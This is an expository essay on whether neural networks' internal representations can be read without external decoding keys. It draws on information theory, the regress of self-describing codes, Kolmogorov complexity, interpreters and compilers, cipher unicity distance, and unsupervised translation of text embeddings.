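# Whether a system can interpret its own internal representations without external decoding keys

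## What it means to read an internal representation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through several stages of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs come out right. Between input and output, the network produces further lists of numbers, its internal representations, which researchers study to learn what information the network has about its input. The lists include no explanation of what the numbers stand for. The question is whether anyone, including the network itself, can work out their meaning from what is inside the network, or whether this always requires something from outside, such as labels, a second network, a human language, or a history of use.

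Reading internal representations was hardly a problem in older artificial intelligence. A traditional symbolic program might represent a sentence as a parse tree or a logical formula, which a researcher can read directly. A neural network holds only lists of numbers. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) explains that researchers typically train a separate classifier to find out whether a given grammatical distinction is present in those numbers. Even a parse tree is readable only because a programmer labeled its branches in a notation that other people share, using terms such as "noun phrase."

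### A digit classifier without its labels

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, used networks small enough to describe completely. They were trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The input is a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Two layers of 50 units follow, and then a last layer of ten. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight and adds up the products. Units in the middle layers then apply a simple fixed function to the sum. Each network has 42,200 weights (784 × 50, plus 50 × 50, plus 50 × 10), not counting any constants that the units add. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, so it changes with every picture.

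Each of the ten outputs stands for a digit, and the highest output gives the answer. The programmer labeled the training answers using a list that matches outputs to digits. This list is kept separately from the network, and the weights don't explicitly record the pairing. Suppose someone deletes the list and shuffles the ten output units, moving each together with its weights. The network still does the same arithmetic, and two clear pictures of a seven will still usually make the same output highest. But the step from "the fourth output is highest" to "this is a seven" is missing. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten outputs with ten digits, and a person who has the shuffled network but hasn't yet looked for patterns in its weights has no reason to prefer any of them.

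Without the list of labels, the network's mistakes also disappear, in a sense. Suppose a sloppy seven triggers the output that used to be labelled "one". This is an error according to the list, but without the list one could equally hold that the output stands for ones and sloppy sevens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use it to challenge the idea that correlation settles what a network's states represent. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs and has misfired, or represents both dogs and badly lit horses and is working correctly.

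A person can find out which of a network's outputs stands for "three" by showing it a picture of a three and seeing which output rises. This requires the person to know already that the picture shows a three, so the label still comes from outside the network.

### One byte, three readings

Computer files pose the same problem in a simpler form. A text editor displays the byte 01000001 as the letter A, a program doing arithmetic treats it as the number 65, and an image program draws it as a grey dot about a quarter of the way from black to white. *Binary and Data Representation*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Systems, gives the example of a byte that is a "Z" in a text editor and could be part of a fish's tail in a graphics program. The chapter states that "Bits have no inherent meaning". Letters have particular bit patterns because programs follow ASCII, a table chosen by a standards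 committee.

A *code* is a set of states that stand for something else, here the 256 possible bytes. The *content* of a state is what it stands for. A *decoding rule* is the whole mapping from states to contents, such as the ASCII table. A *decoding key* is the information that picks out one decoding rule from the possible ones. With three candidate rules, the key can be as small as the remark "this is text" or the ending of a file name. But the remark helps only a reader who already has the ASCII table. For anyone else, the key would have to include the table.

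A *re-encoding* is a reversible change to how information is written. If someone turns every 0 in a file into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, the byte above becomes 10111110. The old rules now give the number 190 and a pale grey, but a new rule that flips the bits back before reading them gives the original results. A network's activations can be re-encoded too. If two units in a middle layer are swapped, together with all the weights into and out of them, the layer's activation lists its numbers in a different order, but the network's output stays the same for every picture.

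### Information and what it leaves out

The technical notion of information does not support the inference that a state stands for something because it carries enough information about it. Claude Shannon founded information theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by setting meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and considering only which message a sender had picked from a set of possible ones. In an introduction to Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equivalent as regards information.

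Two of Shannon's quantities are indispensable all the same. Both build on entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome, which for a fair coin is one bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, so that

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In Shannon's example, a sender transmits 0s and 1s with equal probability, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred. A receiver who sees a 0 can be 99 per cent sure that the sender sent a 0. The conditional entropy is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), about 0.081 bits per symbol, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.919 bits. If noise makes the received symbol independent of the sent one, the conditional entropy is one bit and the mutual information is zero.

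Even without noise, a reader can learn nothing from a signal if she doesn't know the convention behind it. For example, a lamp might show green or red to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, with a coin toss having settled in advance which colour means yes. For a person who knows how the coin fell, the colour removes all uncertainty, so the mutual information between colour and answer is one bit. A second person who sees the lamp just as clearly but doesn't know the result of the toss learns nothing about the answer, because for her the conditional entropy of the answer, given the colour, is still one bit. Learning the key would remove exactly that one bit of uncertainty.

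The shuffled digit classifier has the same problem as the lamp, on a larger scale. Its outputs carry as much information about the digits as they did before shuffling, but the reader no longer knows which output stands for which digit. If all 3,628,800 pairings are equally likely, the missing information is log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. Lässig proposes measuring this kind of missing information with the conditional entropy H(I|R), where R is the representation and I its possible interpretations, and calls it representational ambiguity. Whether relations among a network's units can reduce it must be tested by experiment.

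Information alone also can't determine what a state represents, because a state can carry information about many things at once. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to a bright patch beside a darker one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, and a small element of some texture. Many researchers therefore call a state a representation only if it meets a further condition, usually that the system uses it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) stresses that use is causal, so statistics alone cannot establish it. In the experiment it cites, electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons shifted an animal's report of what it saw towards the direction of motion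 to which those neurons respond most strongly.

### Three questions that need different evidence

To ask whether a system can interpret its own representations is to ask at least three things at once.

If a system's internals fix the content of its states, then two systems with the same weights, wiring and activations cannot differ in what their states stand for. Narrow representationalists hold a similar view about conscious experience, that two molecularly identical brains must have identical contents. Lässig takes this view as a conditional starting point. The standard test case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The software equivalent would be a random-number generator that happened to print the 42,200 weights of the trained classifier. Classical theories that ground content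 in evolutionary history, or in a record of successful use, have to deny that the duplicate's states stand for anything. Landau and Keren see more promise in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's milder position, on which the duplicate starts without settled content and acquires it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. On Shea's position, internals still don't fix content, because the person and the duplicate are at first identical inside, yet only the person's states have settled content.

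An outsider can recover the content from the internals alone if some procedure, given only the weights, wiring and activations, identifies contents better than guessing would. The procedure may not use labelled examples or anything else that already pairs states with contents. Success comes in degrees. For the shuffled classifier, an outsider who reduced the uncertainty from 21.8 bits to five would have recovered much of the content, but not all of it.

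To read its own internal state, a system must correctly report what the state represents, and the report must depend on the state. If an experimenter alters the state, the report should change to match. A correct report is weaker evidence if any observer could have composed it from the system's inputs and outputs, because that requires no access to the internal state. Using a state is also not enough, since a digit classifier uses its middle layers on every picture but reports nothing about them.

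The answers can come apart. The classifier cannot report on its own layers, as its only outputs are ten scores for digits, yet that does nothing to stop an outsider from finding a telling pattern in its weights. The opposite arrangement is just as possible. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but only elaborate further processing can extract it. A person's own brain has that processing. As Baker and colleagues observe, one could therefore say that the retina represents the object's identity for its owner and not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power, much as an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those with the decryption key and the means to use it. (Even the owner reports the cat in front of her, and not the state of her retina.)

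If a system's internals do not determine the content of its representations, no procedure confined to those internals can be right in every possible case, because it would have to give the same answer for Swampman and for the man he duplicates. It could still be right nearly always in a world where such duplicates never occur. Even if the internals do determine the content completely, it might still be impossible in practice to recover.

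### What counts as external

Something is external if the system's weights, wiring and activations do not contain it. Baker and colleagues note that one can also extend the cognitive system to include the body or even parts of the environment. The narrower boundary is useful because anyone who has a copy of the network and can record its activity has access to everything inside it, but it leaves some awkward cases.

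Training data are external, but they leave internal traces in the weights, and these traces can last. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports experiments on 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then received the same final training data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but a measurable difference in their internal representations persisted, even through a stress test of 50,000 further updates. An outsider may use such traces freely. But a theory on which the training history itself fixes a representation's content appeals to a past event, which is external however clear a trace it left.

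Sensors are external too, and so is the fact that a given input number comes from a given pixel. When a person first puts on prism glasses that flip her view left to right, she reaches left for an object on her right, even though her visual states carry as much information about its position as before. The glasses have changed how the world is linked to her eyes. How much this link matters for a language model, which receives only text, depends on one's theory of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts internalist accounts, on which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, with externalist accounts, which look to embodied action, social participation or truth-governed inquiry. On an internalist account, the model's lack of sensors may not matter.

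A second network is external even if its makers trained it on the same data, and if its outputs have known labels, it supplies a decoding key. Lässig, whose method relies on such labelled networks, anticipates this objection and replies that the decoders discover structure already present in the network, whereas a convention like the JPEG image format imposes structure. This reply has some force on whether the internals fix the content, but much less on whether an outsider could recover the content from the internals alone, because somebody still had to label the reference networks. A second network without labels provides only a comparison, and Landau and Keren argue that similarity between two networks' representations does not fix what either represents. A state's content is also not reliably preserved when the state is moved to another model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of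 Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activation states injected into a different model had measurable effects there, but the text that model then wrote diverged in content from the source's.

The digit classifier does not contain the word "three", but if phrasing an answer in English counted as outside help, every system would fail by definition. A more useful rule lets a procedure write its findings in English, provided that it did not get the match between states and English words from someone who already knew it. Although language models seem better placed than the classifier, because their weights hold a great deal of information about how words relate to one another, the table that matches a model's numbered outputs to pieces of text is normally stored in a separate file. Without that file, the outputs are unlabelled, like the ten shuffled digits, and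 there are tens of thousands of them to identify.

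## Why a code cannot state its own decoding rule

Storing the key together with the code looks like an easy remedy for missing labels. Maps come with legends, and a programmer could append the list of ten digits to the file that holds the classifier's weights. But a legend consists of more symbols, and a reader needs a rule for those as well. The general argument against the remedy concerns a string of symbols considered apart from whoever wrote it and whatever reads it. It has four premises:

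1. Any string admits more than one decoding rule.
2. Whatever selects one of these rules is either part of the string or outside it.
3. If it is part of the string, it consists of symbols, which also admit more than one decoding rule. Something must then select a rule for that part, and the second premise applies again.
4. A finite string cannot contain an endless series of such parts.

So something outside the string selects the rule. If it is a manual or a table, it is also a string, and something outside it must select the rule for reading it. This regress ends only at a reader that responds to symbols in one definite way without consulting instructions.

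The first premise is easy to prove for strings of bits. Flipping every bit of the byte 01000001 except the second and the last gives 11111111, so under the rule "flip these six bits, then read a number" the byte stands for 255. Other patterns of flips produce every other number from 0 to 255, and the same method can turn a long file into any other file of equal length. These rules look contrived beside the ordinary readings of the byte as a letter, a number or a shade of grey. But a reader needs a standard of simplicity to dismiss a rule as contrived, and the source of that standard needs explaining too.

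The third premise meets more resistance, but it holds even for a label that describes its own encoding, because more than one rule can make such a label true. Suppose two text encodings, code-1 and code-2, are identical except that they swap the bytes for the digits 1 and 2. An author using code-1 begins her document with the label "code-1", and an author using code-2 begins his with "code-2". The two labels consist of the same bytes, because the byte for 1 in code-1 is the byte for 2 in code-2, and each label is true under its own rule. Checking whether a label is consistent with itself may eliminate some rules, but it can leave several, and the policy of checking already has to come from the reader.

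Digital archivists face this regress in practice. CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012), a standard for digital archives that came out of space-data work, calls whatever maps stored bits to something meaningful Representation Information. A file of astronomical data in the FITS format needs the FITS standard, plus a dictionary for any keywords the standard lacks. If the standard is itself a digital file, it needs its own Representation Information. Kilbride, who writes for the Digital Preservation Coalition, remarks that at face value this implies "a sort of recursive absurdity", in which nobody can make sense of one item without a map of all knowledge. According to *Digital Preservation Challenges, Infrastructures and Evaluations*, the recursion ends at the Designated Community, the standard's term for the people the archive expects to understand its holdings.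 If that community already knows enough, the Digital Curation Centre points out, it may need no Representation Information at all. The archive chooses this community and may have to add more explanation when the community changes.

### What the mathematics adds

Could a measurement of information do the selecting instead? Shannon's mutual information cannot, because it is the same for every reversible way of writing the code. If X is the digit in a picture, Y is the activation of a middle layer, and f is any re-encoding, then

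I(X; f(Y)) = I(X; Y).

Since f is reversible, f(Y) equals f(y) exactly when Y equals y. Learning either value therefore leaves the same uncertainty about X. The function f might swap two units, triple every number, or encrypt the whole list with a fixed key, and the mutual information with the digits would not change. Shuffling the classifier's outputs was one example of this.

A second result concerns representational ambiguity, H(I|R). Take the interpretation I to be the whole decoding rule, a one-to-one pairing D of n symbols with n contents. A reader sees a string r, and D(r) is the message that r would express under D. By Bayes' rule,

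P(D | r) ∝ P(D) × P(D(r)),

where P(D(r)) is the probability, before anyone sees r, that the sender would send that message. Now suppose that the reader starts with all rules equally probable, and that exchanging contents throughout a message never changes its probability. Every rule then gives r a message of the same probability, so the string favours none of them. The reader ends where she began:

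H(I | R) = H(I) = log₂ n!.

Specifying which of ten symbols stands for which of ten contents takes 21.8 bits, as with the shuffled classifier, and a longer string does not reduce that number. A reader can tell from the string that its second and third symbols are alike and so have the same content, but not what that content is.

The result depends entirely on the symmetry. In the example of the lamp with the forgotten coin toss, if yes and no are equally likely every evening, the watcher is no closer to knowing which colour means yes after a year. But if the watcher knows that the answer is yes on 80 per cent of evenings, independently each time, then after eight green lights and two red ones the odds that green means yes are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.003 bits. (Shannon used the term "unicity distance" for the length of text at which a cipher's key becomes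 essentially unique.) The lamp is the same in both cases, and the watcher can decode it in the second only by knowing from another source how often the answer is yes.

Lässig acknowledges a similar dependence in his own work. His experiments measure H(I|R,C), where the context C consists of the fact that the system is a neural network, its dataset and architecture, and the property the decoder should look for. He considers this a practical limitation, since a decoder trained on many kinds of network might infer the context from a network's structure.

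### Simplicity needs a machine

A reader who knows nothing about the messages could still prefer the simplest decoding rule, or the rule that yields the simplest message. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer U print x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because hardly any sequence of that length can be printed by a much shorter program.

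The subscript U matters, because a program is a string too and needs a computer to run it. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V, meaning computers that can simulate every other, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is because U can run a program that simulates V. Any program for V runs on U with this simulator placed in front, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the simulator's length. The same reasoning works with U and V swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer simulator, so it depends on U and V but not on x.

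The theorem sets no limit on the size of c, so the choice of computer can make any string simple. For any string s, such as a record of a million coin tosses, one can build a computer W that prints s when its program is the single bit 0. When a program begins with 1, W ignores that bit and runs the rest exactly as U would. W is universal, and for every other string it needs at most one bit more than U. Yet K_W(s) = 1, the lowest possible value. The theorem still holds, because a simulator of W written for U must contain s or a program that prints s, which makes c about a million bits for the coin tosses. Any decoding rule can likewise be made simple by building it into the computer used to measure complexity.

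Defenders of simplicity can reply that nobody uses W, and that a person who fixes an ordinary programming language before looking at the data cannot rig the result. If the simulator takes a few thousand bits and the data take many millions, the choice among ordinary languages barely affects which explanation is shortest. This is a sound reason to trust simplicity in science, but it depends on someone having chosen the language beforehand. Simplicity also does little to decide between rules that mirror each other, such as "green means yes" and "green means no", which have practically the same length in any reasonable language. The same is true of most of the 3,628,800 pairings of outputs with digits.

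### Files and programs that seem to explain themselves

Computers contain many objects that appear to carry their own decoding rule. The clearest example is the file header. A document in XML, a common format for structured text, can begin with a declaration that names its character encoding. The W3C, which maintains the XML specification, notes that a program apparently has to know the encoding before it can read the declaration, and calls this "a hopeless situation" in the general case.

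An XML document can declare its own encoding because the possible encodings and opening characters are limited. The specification assumes that each program supports a finite set of encodings, and a document outside the two default encodings must begin with the characters `<?xml` unless external information comes with it. A program can therefore compare the first few bytes with a short table. The hexadecimal bytes 3C 3F 78 6D indicate an encoding that agrees with ASCII on the basic characters, while 4C 6F A7 94 indicate EBCDIC, a family of encodings from IBM mainframes. The program can then read the declaration, which names the exact encoding.

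XML's designers had argued about whether a document could legitimately state its own encoding. Nicol (1996) called an early proposal for an internal label a hack and maintained that the only correct place to indicate a document's encoding was outside the document. Jelliffe answered that the encodings in use fall into a few basic formats, distinguished by bits per character and byte order, and that a known first string is enough to tell them apart. Jelliffe was right about the encodings people use, but Nicol's objection holds for strings in general. Cowan (2011) later noted that detection would fail on some hypothetical encodings and gave an imaginary example called "us-bscii". Detection also relies on a table of first bytes, which is itself a decoding key built into every program that reads XML. The W3C warns that the label no longer works if software converts a document to another encoding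 without updating the declaration.

A self-extracting archive goes further than a header because it contains both compressed data and the program that decompresses them, so the recipient needs no separate software. The file includes the decoding rule for its data, but the decoding rule for the program's instructions is built into the processor. A different kind of processor cannot run the program without an emulator. Even a single chip can decode the same byte in two ways. On the Intel-compatible processors in many personal computers, the byte 01000001 is an instruction to add one to a certain register in 32-bit mode, but in 64-bit mode it is a prefix that modifies the next instruction.

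The archive shows that a string can include almost all of its decoding rule. The rest may be a single processor design shared by millions of files. The regress stops at the processor because its circuits respond directly to the bits, without looking up what an instruction means.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and it can be written in the language it interprets. The language then appears to be fully explained in its own terms. In *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages*, a reprint of a 1972 paper, Reynolds (1998) coined the word "meta-circular" for this case. His interpreter fits on half a page and implements each feature of the language using that same feature. For example, to apply a function to an argument, it evaluates the function expression and the argument expression, then applies the first result to the second.

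A meta-circular interpreter, which is written in the language it defines, does not fully determine how programs in that language behave. Suppose a program applies a function that always returns 3 to an expression whose evaluation never finishes. Under call by value, the computer evaluates the argument first, so the program runs forever. Under call by name, it evaluates an argument only if the function uses it, so the program returns 3. Reynolds showed that the same interpreter text defines a call-by-value language on a call-by-value host and a call-by-name language on a call-by-name host. Similarly, a reader who thinks that the built-in function `succ` subtracts one, when it adds one, will find nothing in the interpreter to correct the mistake.

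Reynolds rewrote the interpreter step by step until the host language's order of evaluation made no difference. Strachey and Wadsworth (2000) credit him with showing that continuations solve the problem. A continuation is a function that represents the rest of a computation, and passing it explicitly fixes the order of the steps in the program's text. A text can therefore remove a particular ambiguity, at least for readers who agree about the rest of the language, but not every ambiguity at once, because the rewritten interpreter still relies on the host language to define how to apply a function or test a condition. Reynolds suggested defining `succ` in elementary mathematics, but that definition still requires a reader who understands mathematics.

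*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a case in which the missing piece of the rule can be located exactly. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into a binary, which a processor executes. The C compiler is itself written in C. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler handles it with what amounts to the rule "on finding `\n`, return `\n`". This rule doesn't include the number that the computer uses to store the character.

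Thompson explained how such a circular definition gets started, using the example of adding `\v`, the vertical tab, to a compiler. Writing "on finding `\v`, return `\v`" fails at first, because the existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol. The programmer therefore looks up its ASCII code, 11, and writes "on finding `\v`, return 11". She compiles this version and installs the binary as the new official compiler. She can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the source compiles because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11.

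After the last step, the source for this rule no longer contains the number 11. If the programmer had misread the table and typed 12, the final source would be the same, and each new compiler would build the 12 into the next one. No one could tell from the source which number had been typed. Thompson used the same mechanism to make a point about security. He planted code in a compiler's binary that let him log in to any system built with that compiler, and that reinserted itself whenever the compiler recompiled its own clean source.

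### Messages that compel a reading

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, defended the idea that some messages carry their meaning with them. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the chapter "The Location of Meaning" distinguishes three layers. The frame message shows that an object is something to decode, the outer message leads a finder to the right decoding method, and the inner message is the content the sender intended. If a note in Japanese washes ashore in a bottle, the sealed bottle supplies the frame message, the look of the script supplies the outer message, and the text supplies the inner message. A sentence in English saying that the note is in Japanese would help only a finder who reads English. Hofstadter therefore held that the outer message must consist of triggers, patterns that prompt a suitable finder to work out the decoding method, rather than another text that needs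 decoding.

He accepted the regress and ended it at the same point as the four premises. Brains are physical objects governed by the laws of physics, so they can respond to a pattern without first receiving instructions for reading it. His claim about compulsion builds on this. He thought the regularities in a record of Bach's music drifting through space might lead quite alien finders to reconstruct much of its content. He thought a record of John Cage's chance-based music would not have this effect, because its interest depends on a musical culture that the finders don't have. In his view, an object has meaning to the extent that it acts on intelligence in a predictable way.

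A message that includes its own decoding instructions still assumes a class of readers who can understand them. Kilbride compares the archivists' problem to the gold discs aboard the Voyager spacecraft. An engraving on the cover gives the playing speed in units of time based on the hydrogen atom, since hydrogen is the same everywhere. But the finder must also perceive line drawings, recognize them as instructions, and connect a sketch of two circles with hydrogen. Hofstadter saw this difficulty and compared meaning to weight, which seems to belong to an object only as long as everyone lives in the same gravity. He suggested that calling a message's meaning intrinsic does little harm if all intelligent beings respond to patterns in much the same way.

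With that condition attached, his view is compatible with the regress argument. It is then a claim about how much readers have in common, similar to the claim that any two ordinary programming languages can simulate each other with a short program. It may well be true of humans and many possible aliens. Whether it holds between a human researcher and a language model, or between two networks with different histories, is an empirical question.

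### From strings to running systems

The regress argument proves that a string alone does not determine what it stands for. For example, a saved copy of the digit classifier is a string of 168,800 bytes, which stores 42,200 weights at 32 bits each. Someone who received it without knowing the file format could not even be sure how to divide the bytes into numbers.

A running network differs from a string because part of it responds to the rest. The second layer of the classifier applies its weights to the 50 numbers from the first layer. If an experimenter swaps two of those numbers without swapping the matching weights, the ten scores will generally change. The second layer therefore works with one way of writing the first layer's activations and not with others, and it needs no separate instructions to do this. The regress can end at a reader of this sort inside the system, just as a living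 cell contains the machinery that translates its own genes. The four premises allow this because they require a reader outside the string, and a running system contains more than a string.

Thompson's compiler illustrates the same point. Its source alone does not determine which number `\v` stands for, but the source and the installed binary together fix it at 11. That 11 moves the paper in a printer down to the next tab stop only because of how printers work and what the committee that drew up ASCII decided. Similarly, the classifier's wiring determines which pictures make its fourth output highest, but the regress argument does not settle whether that is enough to make the output stand for sevens.

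Recovering content without an external key requires breaking one of the assumptions behind these proofs. One way is to know something about the messages, as the lamp's watcher did when she knew that yes was the more common answer. Codebreakers have relied on this method for more than a thousand years. A second way is to find structure among the states that is asymmetric enough for only one pairing of states and contents to fit. A third is to derive the rule from how the system uses its states.

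## Reading a code without being given the key

People design ciphers to be unreadable without the key, so ciphers are a hard test of whether knowledge about the messages can replace the key. In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a shuffled alphabet, and the sender replaces each letter with the one in the same position in the shuffled alphabet. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A computer that tried a billion keys per second would take almost 13 billion years to try them all.

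Codebreakers can skip this search because the substitution renames letters without changing how often they occur or which letters they appear next to. In English, E, T, A and O are the most common letters, TH and ER are common pairs, and SS and EE are common doubles. If Q is the most frequent symbol in an intercepted text, it probably stands for E. If XJQ keeps turning up, it is probably THE, which suggests that X is T and J is H. Each guess fills in part of other words, and a wrong one soon produces a sequence that no English word contains.

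A codebreaker can use some statistics before identifying a single letter. William Friedman's index of coincidence is the chance that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. It is about 6.7 per cent for English and 3.8 per cent for random letters, and a simple substitution does not change it. A text that scores 6.7 per cent is therefore likely to be ordinary language under a simple substitution, whatever the key.

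### How much text a codebreaker needs

Shannon worked out how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Let K be the key, M a message of n letters, and C the ciphertext. For someone who has the key, the message and the ciphertext determine each other, so the key and the ciphertext together have the same entropy as the key and the message together. If the sender chose the key independently of the message, that entropy is H(K) + H(M). Subtracting the entropy of the ciphertext gives the uncertainty about the key that remains for someone who has only the ciphertext:

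H(K|C) = H(K) + H(M) − H(C).

This is the representational ambiguity H(I|R) for the case where the interpretation is a cipher key. The ciphertext's entropy is at most log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per letter. English has an entropy of only about 1.5 bits per letter, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy D, and so

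H(K|C) ≥ H(K) − nD.

Each letter of ciphertext removes at most D bits of uncertainty about the key. A substitution key has an entropy of log₂ 26!, about 88.4 bits, so the uncertainty cannot reach zero before

U = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

U is the unicity distance. The inequality shows only that shorter texts are not enough, but a rough count suggests that slightly longer ones are. About one in 2^(nD) strings of n letters is passable English. If wrong keys turn the ciphertext into more or less random strings, the number of wrong keys that happen to yield English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2n). For ten letters that is around 10¹⁷ keys, and for 40 letters it is about a trillionth of one key. (Short messages also leave out many letters of the alphabet, and no analysis can find the partner of a letter that never occurs. The figure of 28 therefore indicates when the message becomes readable,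 which can happen before the whole key is known.)

No length of ciphertext is enough to determine a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by its own random amount and never reuses the list of shifts. The ciphertext WNAIW decrypts to WATER if the shifts were 0, 13, 7, 4 and 5, and to RIVER if they were 5, 5, 5, 4 and 5. Every other five-letter word fits equally well with some other list. The key adds 4.7 bits of entropy per letter, while redundancy can remove only 3.2. The remaining 1.5 bits per letter equal the uncertainty about the message before anyone intercepted the ciphertext.

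A code is vulnerable if its user repeatedly applies the same rule to messages that have patterns. Trained networks reuse the same rule because their weights stay fixed across inputs. Patterns are needed too, because if all sequences of letters were equally likely, the redundancy D would be zero and the unicity distance infinite. In that symmetric case, no string can reveal its own decoding rule.

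The codebreaker uses knowledge of English in place of the key, and that knowledge comes from outside the ciphertext. It helps less than a label would, because the same table of English letter frequencies applies to every substitution cipher in English and doesn't show what Q stands for in a particular one. The table can also mislead. Ernest Vincent Wright wrote the novel *Gadsby* without the letter E, so a codebreaker who started on an enciphered page of it by matching the most common symbol to E would be wrong.

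The digit classifier provides much less information for this method. Suppose an observer sees only which of the ten shuffled outputs is highest for each picture, and knows how often each digit occurs in MNIST. The 60,000 training pictures include 6,742 ones and 5,421 fives, the most and least common digits, so the observer could probably identify both from a long record. But there are 5,923 zeros and 5,918 sixes, and a few misclassified pictures could reverse their order. The pictures also come in no meaningful sequence, so the observer can't look for common pairs like TH.

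### Translating one network's code into another's

Language models offer far richer statistics. Many represent a word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Conneau and colleagues treated the word embeddings of two languages somewhat like a ciphertext and a body of known text. Without a bilingual dictionary, they trained a second network to distinguish mapped embeddings from genuine ones, and trained the mapping from one language to the other to make that distinction harder. They then translated a word by finding a close neighbour of its mapped embedding in the other language.

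Most common words in one language have a counterpart in the other's vocabulary, an advantage that whole texts lack. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took on the harder case of whole texts in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor access to the encoder, the model that produced the embeddings. The attacker can, however, run any text through a different encoder. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen embeddings into the second encoder's space.

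Vec2vec translates embeddings between the two encoders' spaces through a shared intermediate space. It is trained to produce translations that a second network cannot tell from genuine embeddings. It is also trained to return an embedding to its starting point when translating it into the other space and back, and to keep pairs of embeddings about as similar as they were. The training never uses pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text. The two encoders processed separate sets of a million passages, drawn from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

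To test the translations, Jha and colleagues took batches of 8,192 new texts from the same collection and checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any other in the batch. They tested 20 combinations of source and target encoder, and the correct target was closest 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. Six combinations were easy because the encoders were built on the same underlying model and their embeddings nearly matched without translation, so the main evidence comes from the other 14. For example, when embeddings from an encoder called GTE were translated to match one called GTR, the correct target was closest 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 0 per cent without translation.

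The translator's success depended on how many stolen embeddings it had. With 10,000 GTE embeddings, it found the right text only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for 50,000 and 92 per cent for a million. These figures are for one training method, and a better one might need fewer embeddings. Training was also delicate. Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several runs, and removing the round-trip requirement alone reduced the success rate for GTE and GTR from 91 per cent to zero.

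The translations carried over well to tweets but unevenly to medical records, where success between encoders built on different models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Jha and colleagues showed that even imperfect translations leaked content by using an existing tool to reconstruct text from the embeddings. They recovered some information about up to 80 per cent of 50 sampled company emails, as judged by another language model. The 80 per cent figure came from a favourable pair of encoders, and the reconstructions were loose paraphrases with occasional names and dates.

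Vec2vec shows that someone can read a network's representations without any labelled examples from that network, but the method still relies on a good deal of outside information. The attacker knows that the hidden documents are English text, and the training passages for both encoders came from the same collection, a closer match than a real attacker could count on. Most importantly, the second encoder supplies a decoding key, as a labelled reference network would, because anyone can type in a sentence and see the embedding it produces.

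Schnaus and colleagues (2025) tried to match images with text, a wider gap, again without paired examples. They used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which each contain 100 categories of pictures. Identifying the correct pairing of 100 categories with 100 names takes log₂ 100!, or about 525 bits, of information, all of which a blind method has to get from similarities within the images and within the text. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that results from such restricted settings do not scale to realistic collections of images and text, where one picture fits many descriptions and vice versa.

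### Do networks converge on the same code?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed a possible explanation for why networks with different designs and training data have embeddings of similar shape: networks become more alike as they grow more capable, because they are all modelling the same world. On this view, a vision model and a language model would gradually arrive at the same representation of reality, even though one receives only pictures and the other only text. Barez, Wu and colleagues count this among the field's core hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms.

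If the hypothesis is true, knowing one good model's code reveals a great deal about every other good model's code, much as knowing English helps a codebreaker with any cipher based on English. Jha and colleagues conjecture a stronger version, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without any paired examples. They regard vec2vec as evidence for this version.

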